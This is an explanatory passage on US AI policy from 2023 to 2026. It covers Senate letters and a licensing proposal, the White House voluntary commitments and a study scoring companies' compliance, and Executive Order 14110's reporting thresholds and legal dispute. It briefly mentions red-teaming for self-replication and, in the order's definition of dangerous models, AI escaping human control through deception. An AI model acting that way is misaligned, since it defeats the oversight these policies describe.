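Some companies may have answered the 2023 letters privately. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company meant to reply to Warner's April letter "in due course", according to CyberScoop's *Sen. Warner*. But without published answers, outsiders cannot tell what senators learned or compare the companies' precautions.

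Warner took a different approach with his 2024 letters, which asked companies what they were doing to honour an agreement on deceptive AI content in elections. That August, he released 20 replies and named four companies that had sent none: Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), many companies had clear policies against misuse but gave little detail on how they enforced them. Publication let journalists and rival firms check the answers and gave companies more reason to reply.

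A senator's letter achieves little if a company is willing to ignore it. In 2023 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Meta to ask whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. Two years later he complained in another letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company had ignored the question (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). That same month, the Federal Trade Commission included Meta in its inquiry into companion chatbots, which the company could not ignore.

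Senators still use letters. In March 2026, Warner and five colleagues wrote to six AI companies about military use, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). A senator can send a letter without a vote and within days of an event, while Congress needs far longer to pass a law.

### The licensing proposal

Blumenthal and Hawley had begun working on a law before they wrote to Meta. Their subcommittee held a hearing on 16 May with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Blumenthal opened it with a recording of software imitating his voice, based on his Senate speeches. ChatGPT had written the words, which included a warning about what happens when "technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix, 2023).

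Altman proposed a new agency that would grant and revoke licences to develop AI models above a certain level of capability. According to Brookings' *The US government should regulate AI if it wants to lead*, he also wanted governments to agree on a common approach to licensing and auditing. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses, with stricter rules for a chatbot that interviews job applicants than for one that books flights. Marcus warned against trusting companies to regulate themselves and wanted scientists to work with government on evaluating models.

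Requiring a licence would give an agency power over a model before any harm occurred, which consumer and privacy laws seldom do. It could also protect large companies from competition, because they can more easily afford the tests and lawyers an application requires. Revoking a licence would not affect weights that people had already downloaded.

Hawley included licensing in five principles he published on 7 June, the day after the letter to Meta. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) also lists a right for individuals to sue over harm from AI, a ban on collecting sensitive personal data without consent, age limits, and restrictions on AI technology moving to and from China.

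At the July hearing the senators asked how such a law might work. Amodei wanted mandatory testing and auditing, but warned that approval would be "a rubber stamp" until officials could measure a model's dangers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that the government remove a system from the market if it broke certain rules, and allow it back only after the company showed that it would not break them again. Russell thought the threat of losing a product would push companies to understand their systems better.

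On 8 September Blumenthal and Hawley published a short outline for a law. An independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. It could audit licence holders. People harmed by AI could sue the companies responsible, and developers would have to disclose information about their models' training data, limits and accuracy. The subcommittee discussed regulation again on 12 September with Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chip company Nvidia and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University (Miller 2023, *Transcript*).

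### Schumer's forums and what Congress passed

Separately, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young between September and December 2023. Altman, Zuckerberg and Musk attended the first, on 13 September, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer kept the forums closed to the public so that participants could speak frankly. Hawley stayed away from the first forum and objected that it gave the largest technology companies a private audience with the senators who might regulate them.

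In May 2024 the four organisers published a policy roadmap. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most of the rule-writing to Senate committees. They did not propose the licensing system that Blumenthal and Hawley had outlined.

Blumenthal and Hawley's first AI bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, also failed. They introduced it in June 2023. Section 230 is a 1996 law that largely protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The bill would have denied that protection to companies sued over the output of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate in December to pass it without a recorded vote, but Ted Cruz objected. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill or any law requiring a licence for frontier models.

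The next Congress acted on the first kind of misuse on Warner's August list. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz had introduced with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, became law in May 2025. The act makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require AI developers to test their models or to stop them from generating such images.

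## The White House's voluntary commitments

While the Senate discussed licences for AI developers, the White House asked companies to make voluntary commitments. Seven companies agreed to eight commitments on 21 July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing new models, protecting their weights and publishing safety reports. The White House attached no penalty for breaking them, and the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available. A study of the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 found evidence that they had done about half of what they promised.

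### The May meeting and the DEF CON test

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Joe Biden briefly joined the meeting and told them that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. The White House (2023) reported that the group discussed the need for more openness about AI systems, better ways to evaluate them, and protection against attackers. The executives agreed that safeguards needed more work, but committed only to further talks. The White House later held a second meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request.

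The administration also announced that day that Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI had agreed to take part in a public red-teaming event at DEF CON 31, a large hackers' convention held in August. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), thousands of people would use a platform built by Scale AI to assess how well the companies' models fitted the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. The companies could then fix any faults found. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), an official cited the event as a sign that companies were "stepping up".

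A crowd of hackers may find faults that a small team of specialists misses. But the companies had already released these models, so the results could not affect the decision to release them. The White House set no pass mark and did not require the companies to fix anything.

### Three rounds of promises

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought these seven included most of the companies able to build a frontier model (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

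Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. The administration called the promises a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and was already preparing the executive order that Biden signed in October. It had consulted 20 other governments. Apple signed in July 2024 after launching Apple Intelligence, its own set of AI features, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

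### What the companies promised

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the White House's July text, sets no deadlines and rarely defines success. Its wording still gives some idea of what a company would have to do to keep each promise.

1. Red-teaming: the company has its own staff and independent experts test each major new model. They must pay significant attention to weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication (a model making copies of itself) and societal risks such as bias. A company that tested for only some of these would fall short, but it could still release a model that did badly.
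2. Information sharing: the company sets up or joins a forum that develops common safety standards. The forum "can" also be a place to exchange information about dangers, so a member that shared very little might still comply.
3. Security of model weights: the company stores unreleased weights securely, limits access to employees who need it, and runs a programme to detect threats from insiders.
4. Reports from outsiders: the company offers prizes for finding unsafe behaviour or other weaknesses, or adds its AI systems to an existing "bug bounty", a scheme that pays people who report software faults.
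5. Marking AI content: the company adds a watermark or a record of origin to audio and images, and provides a tool for checking whether its system made them. Text is exempt. The duty covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its marking method, and there is no date by which it must do so.
6. Public reporting: the company publishes a report on each significant new model. The report covers safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, but may omit details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish.
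7. Research on societal risks: the company commits "generally" to empowering its trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Almost any serious work in these areas would count.
8. Help with major problems: the company supports AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, along with education for students, workers and citizens. Here too the text sets no minimum.

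Outsiders can check the fourth and sixth promises most easily, because anyone can see a prize scheme or a published report. They cannot inspect a company's protection against insiders without its permission. Because a security measure on paper may not stop a determined thief, Fist wanted the White House to add ways for companies to prove compliance.

The third promise also put almost no limits on open-weight release. It protected weights that a company wanted to keep secret, and the fact sheet added only that companies should release weights intentionally and after considering the security risks. Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, called this "a gaping hole". Meta had released Llama 2 three days before it signed, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Meta could release a later model's weights without breaking the promise, provided it had considered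 the risks.

### Which models the promises covered

A scope clause further narrowed the July commitments. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released, so these commitments did not cover them. For example, they did not require OpenAI to publish a new report on GPT-4 or Anthropic to offer prizes for finding faults in Claude 2.

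The clause also exempted future models no more powerful than GPT-4, so a company with a weaker model could improve it to GPT-4's level and release it without the promised tests or report. The word "current" was ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, the clause would come to cover most leading models as the technology advanced. If it meant the date of each release, the clause would cover only models more powerful than every rival. The list of examples favours the first reading.

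The eight companies that signed in September agreed to a different threshold. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered any model more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced. This suited firms such as Cohere, which might never have built a model more powerful than any other in the industry. Under this wording, Anthropic would have had to test and report on a successor to Claude 2 even if GPT-4 remained stronger. Smaller models were still not covered by either the July or the September version, which was why Senator Warner had asked the July signatories to extend their promises.

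The September text was less demanding in other ways. Testers had to examine the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model’s capabilities and use case", and information sharing had to respect privacy law and contracts. The relevance limit was sensible, because a company that makes image software has little reason to test whether its model could help with radiological weapons. But it also let each company decide which dangers were relevant. Neither the September text nor its fact sheet shows whether the July companies adopted the new wording.

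### How long the promises last

In both versions, the companies "intend" to keep their promises until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" replace them. This wording is weaker than a promise to continue, but it means the promises don't end when a president leaves office or revokes an executive order. The clause doesn't specify whose rules would count, so a company might argue that a state law or the EU's AI Act had replaced its promises.

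In early 2025, Anthropic removed the commitments from its website, according to the watchdog group The Midas Project, cited in OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. The removal raised doubts about whether the commitments had outlasted the Biden administration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Deleting a web page does not break any of the eight promises, but it makes it harder for customers and journalists to check whether the company is keeping them.

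No U.S. federal law has since triggered the clause, so the 2023 commitments still stand by their own terms. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Donald Trump opposes federal AI legislation and Congress remains deadlocked.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang's team turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. They searched the 16 companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, the team assessed the company's flagship model. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

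OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before it. The average score was 53% in the study's full text and 52% in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
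|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the listed risks |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Only Anthropic clearly described a programme against insider threats |
| Reports from outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
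| Marking AI content | 92% | Companies without audio or image models received full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Help with major problems | 35% | None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

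The two figures for model weights differ because the study scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives the 17% average in the abstract. The tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Model-weight security has the lowest average either way.

The 92% for marking content is misleadingly high because companies with no audio or image models to mark, such as Anthropic, received all four points by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. The overall percentages also give more weight to commitments with more indicators, and public reporting has seven of the 30. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would fall to 49%.

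### Why a low score does not prove a breach

A zero in the study means the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may do more than it publishes. Anthropic described tools for managing employees' access but did not specifically say that it limited access to model weights, so it lost that point. Adobe red-teamed Firefly, its image generator, but did not make clear which risks it had covered, and scored zero for internal testing.

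Companies had promised to publish only some of this information. They had agreed to publish reports on new models, including their red-teaming and safety procedures, but not to describe how they protected model weights from theft. Wang's team accepted that such a description could help an attacker, but argued that most companies could disclose more without weakening their security, since at least one company had met each of the indicators on model weights.

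The scope clause also complicates the scores. The researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024 without first deciding whether it was powerful enough for the commitments to apply. A company that had released nothing more powerful since signing could score badly on reporting without having broken its commitments.

High scores need the same caution, because Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Meta also claimed to have kept the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave no credit for this because they required sharing beyond what a company makes public.

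Missing evidence is a stronger sign of a breach when a company promised to publish something, because a secret report would not keep that promise. An outsider who finds no report on a model covered by the scope clause therefore has good reason to suspect a breach. Only five of the 16 companies had published safety evaluations of their flagship models.

### Other checks, and the Gemini dispute

Journalists published two reviews of the commitments in July 2024, a year after the companies made them. For one, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang's team, the reporter found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, reports from outsiders and public reporting.

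Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) from theirs. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication, although the July text specifically lists it. Meta replied that it tested its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, a possible precursor to self-replication.

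Transformer and Wang's team assessed bug bounties differently. In the team's later study, OpenAI and Microsoft scored 100% on reports from outsiders. The companies may have changed their schemes by the end of 2024, but the study's yes-or-no scoring also gives little weight to what a scheme excludes. Stein-Perlman himself thought the promise was so vague that a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied.

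The clearest public dispute over a particular promise came in 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, in "apparent violation" of its promises to the US government. Google published a model card, a short document about the model and its testing, three weeks after opening the preview to the public. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version.

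British legislators took up the complaint that August. Google answered that it was honouring its public commitments and that its testing had included outside experts and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body (Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025)). The 2023 wording offers some support for both sides. The companies had promised a report for every significant public release within scope, and a preview that anyone can use looks like a public release. But they had not promised to publish the report on the same day. Even if Google's defence is correct, the promise has a serious weakness, because a late report is of little use to people deciding whether to rely on a new model.

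No one appears to have repeated Wang's scoring in 2026, so there is no comparable measure of how the companies have performed since 2024.

### Whether the promises changed anything

Supporters argue that the commitments gave the industry a common set of expectations long before Congress could have passed a law. Several people told Transformer that voluntary promises were quick and flexible, and let policymakers try out ideas they might later make compulsory. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called the commitments a "small but positive first step", according to VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*.

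The best evidence for this view is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House that they would set up or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members can share information about risks that they would not publish, and the forum has issued technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. The timing suggests a connection, but the four founders may have made the promise knowing that they were about to launch the forum.

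The forum's six members were also the six highest scorers in Wang's study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself explains a small part of the gap, because it could earn a company two of the 30 points (about seven percentage points), one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that discusses risks. The members are also mostly large companies that were building frontier models and had published more about them.

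Sceptics think the White House mainly wrote down what companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 months before it signed the commitments. Fist noted that companies already had a financial reason to guard their model weights, because training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars. Every company in Wang's study described what its models could do, which also helps sell them. O'Brien and Miller reported that James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, doubted that technology companies would keep voluntary pledges.

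The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better, since both groups had more than a year to publish evidence. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study cannot measure how much they changed. The scores weaken the claim that the companies were already doing everything on the list, unless they were hiding much of it. The promises may have had more influence on smaller companies that started without a safety programme, though their low scores give little sign of this.

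Wang's team recommended that governments define what counts as success in any future promises, fit the duties to each company's role, and require public reports on compliance. The second recommendation reflects the position of companies such as Salesforce, which sells business software but made the same promises about model weights as OpenAI.

### Could breaking a promise be deception?

In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (July 2023), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that a company that broke its commitments could face an FTC case under Section 5, the ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC had already said it would watch what generative AI companies told the public.

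The FTC could most easily bring such a case over a specific promise. If a company released a powerful new model and never published a report on it, the FTC could point to the company's promise to publish one. The FTC would struggle to prove that a company had failed to commit "generally" to empowering its safety team. The qualifiers in the scope clause would give the company further defences.

The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer made commitments to the White House, though a hospital or bank might consider published safety testing when buying an AI service. A false claim of compliance would make a stronger case, because it concerns something the company has already done or failed to do. Several companies have published accounts of how they meet the commitments, and Wang's team disagreed with some of these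 accounts. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty without specifying that the scheme covered its AI systems. That may just be imprecise wording, and a disagreement with researchers is far from proof of deception.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case based on the 2023 commitments. The possibility of one still gives companies a reason to word their promises cautiously, which reduces their legal risk but makes the promises less useful to the public.

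### The accord of 2026

Three years later Trump also relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting him at the White House. Duball reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), to keep the models from hacking into other systems, and to accept outside audits. An independent committee of each company's board would review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC, which sent new demands to OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later.

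The accord at first had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold its first board review by the same date. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

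These dates will make it easier to see whether a company has acted, which was often impossible with the 2023 promises. The new accord does not replace those promises, because they would end with regulation and the accord is also voluntary.

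## The US executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which legally required some of what companies had promised the White House that July. Developers of the largest AI models had to report their training plans, the protection of their model weights and the results of their safety tests to the Department of Commerce. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, rather than a new law from Congress. The reporting threshold was so high that few, if any, of the models then in use met it. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies may let the government examine some models before release.

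### What companies had to report

Biden's executive order directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Most of these actions concerned the government's own work, such as hiring AI specialists or writing guidance, but Section 4.2 placed duties on private companies.

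*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or escaping human control through deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

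Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from interference
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- how the models performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers

Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for dangers involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for one of these dangers had no result to report. The order did not set a pass mark or let Commerce block a release, so a company could report an alarming result and still launch the model.

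Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. He used a different statute for this, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the Commerce Department had to propose regulations first.

### Where the thresholds lay

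The definition of a dual-use model depends on what the model can do, which a company may not know before training it. Biden therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power and told Commerce to replace or update them as the technology changed.

| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training |
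| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs never reach a cluster's theoretical maximum, and at 40% of it the run would take about a month. Commerce would thus have known where in the United States anyone could train a reportable model within weeks.

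The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. These models learn from sequences such as DNA instead of ordinary text and can be useful to a biologist at a much smaller size than a chatbot.

A common rule gives a rough estimate of the computing power that went into a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

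Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

Llama 2's training compute was about 1/120 of the 10²⁶ threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on some 238 trillion tokens to reach it. If Llama 2 had been trained mainly on biological sequences, its compute would have been more than eight times the lower threshold that applied to such models.

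Only outside estimates exist for GPT-4's training compute. The research group Epoch AI puts the total at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. In July 2023 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 used about 280 billion of its parameters for each token and had trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Applying the rule to those figures gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI has confirmed neither estimate. Both are roughly a fifth of the American threshold but above the 10²⁵ threshold that the EU later chose.

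The order therefore did not require reports on the models that had alarmed governments in 2023. In September 2024 the Commerce Department acknowledged that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The high threshold was partly deliberate, because the reports were meant to give the government notice of the next generation of models, and it spared universities and small companies the paperwork.

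A threshold based on training compute also misses some dangers wherever it is set, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. The threshold does not account for how a company releases a model. Meta, for example, did not have to report on Llama 2, even though it had published the weights.

### The first reports and the proposed rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to selected companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that the administration had used the Defense Production Act "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information". The administration had also proposed the rule on foreign customers of cloud companies.

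The Commerce Department did not publish the companies' reports, so the public could not learn from them whether a model was dangerous, or even which companies had filed. The law allows the department to withhold the reports because a company can request confidential treatment, and an official who wilfully discloses protected information commits a crime.

On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets out a cycle that would have worked as follows:

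1. Each quarter, a company would tell the bureau by email about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months.
2. The bureau would send questions about training, weights, red-teaming and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
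4. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about the work of two or three full-time employees, a small burden for companies that spend millions on a single training run.

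The proposal also raised the network speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. Under that condition, a company could have avoided reporting by splitting its machines between two sites. The bureau left models trained on biological sequences for a separate survey. It took comments until 11 October, but does not appear to have issued a final rule before Biden left office.

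### The AI Safety Institute

Reports would have given officials only the companies' own account of their models. The government needed technical staff and access to the models to examine them itself. In November 2023, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, as Britain was founding its own.

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements would give NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By the end of that year the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

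These agreements gave the government access to models, which Section 4.2 did not, so its testers could look for dangers that the developers had missed. But the agreements were voluntary, and other frontier developers had signed nothing similar. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let the president ensure that industry supplied what the country needed for its defence. Its best-known powers let the government subsidise production and put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Presidents have since used the act widely. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Trump used it to restrict the export of medical goods and to get industry to make more of the supplies the country needed, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies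 to share safety data* (2023).

Biden used section 705, a less familiar part of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he needs it to administer the act. A court can enforce a subpoena, and anyone who wilfully fails to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The fine would be small for a large AI company, but the prison term might worry its executives.

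Republicans objected within weeks. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House energy and commerce committee, called the use of the act inconsistent because Biden had not used it to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Others went further and argued that he had broken the law.

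Criticism of the order's use of the Defense Production Act takes up much of *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the record of a House Oversight Committee hearing held that March. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, argued that the act exists to prevent shortages and that America had no shortage of AI. Even if it had one, he added, collecting test results would not increase production and would only create sensitive documents. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states, who similarly argued that the act lets the government promote production but not "gatekeep and regulate" new technologies.

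The Bureau of Industry and Security answered this argument in its proposed rule. It wrote that manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know which companies could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure enough for military use. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for enemies who might exploit them.

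The wording of Section 705 supports the bureau on the main point. In 2003 Congress added a sentence that expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Such a study need not increase production. When a congressman asked at the hearing whether anyone had used the act to extract information from companies, neither Chilson nor Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute fellow who had criticised the senators' letter to Meta, could name an earlier case, although there were many. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Commerce regularly surveys industries in this way and surveyed the AI sector itself in 1994.

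The same memorandum calls the public arguments against the order "legally dubious", but it also notes that earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Biden wanted reports for as long as companies kept building such models. Mace likewise observed that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had "no logical sunset". A later commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argues that using this part of the act to govern frontier models goes against the marginal role Congress intended for it.

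The bureau's reasoning is more convincing for training plans and computing clusters than for tests of whether a chatbot helps amateurs make a biological weapon. Plans and clusters show what the industry can produce, which such surveys have always measured. The tests have more to do with public safety, and the bureau could connect them to the defence industry only through a longer argument.

Critics also thought Biden had taken over a decision that belonged to Congress, which was then considering 28 AI bills by Chilson's count. Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat at the hearing, replied that the sitting Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that a president had to act on something so urgent. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings agreed that the administration had turned to the act because Congress had not legislated. William Timmons, a Republican, conceded that Congress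 was slow but did not think this gave the president "the right to legislate for us". He was legally correct. The delay may explain why Biden used the act, but his authority had to come from its text. When Jay Obernolte, another Republican, objected in June that the country was not at war, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that defence now depended on technologies such as AI, semiconductors and drones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group opposed to the order, dismissed this in a post, *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), on the grounds that the act is meant to remedy shortages.

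Chilson expected companies to keep models just under the threshold, or move abroad, to avoid reporting. Mace feared that a government database of AI companies' secrets would attract foreign hackers, and reminded the witnesses that someone had hacked Raimondo's email account the year before. The risk was real, since the law punishes officials who leak information but does not prevent hacking, and the bureau itself asked for advice on how to store the data. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, overstated the burden when she told the hearing that companies would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government. Section 4.2 left the testing to companies and required them to report the results.

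According to the Institute for Law & AI, nobody had sued over the reporting requirement by July 2024. Trump revoked the order six months later, and no court appears to have decided whether Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was lawful.

### Revocation and the institute's new name

Trump revoked the order along with many of Biden's others. Three days later, he ordered his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it, including regulations and policies (Federal Register, 2025). The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to demand the same reports again.

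In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept the task of testing models under voluntary agreements, but Lutnick wanted it to focus on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI systems. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

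Early in 2026, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the safeguards on its models. Lawfare concluded that he probably meant Title I, which lets the government direct what companies supply and to whom. That is a far stronger power than the one Biden had used to collect information.

### The order of June 2026

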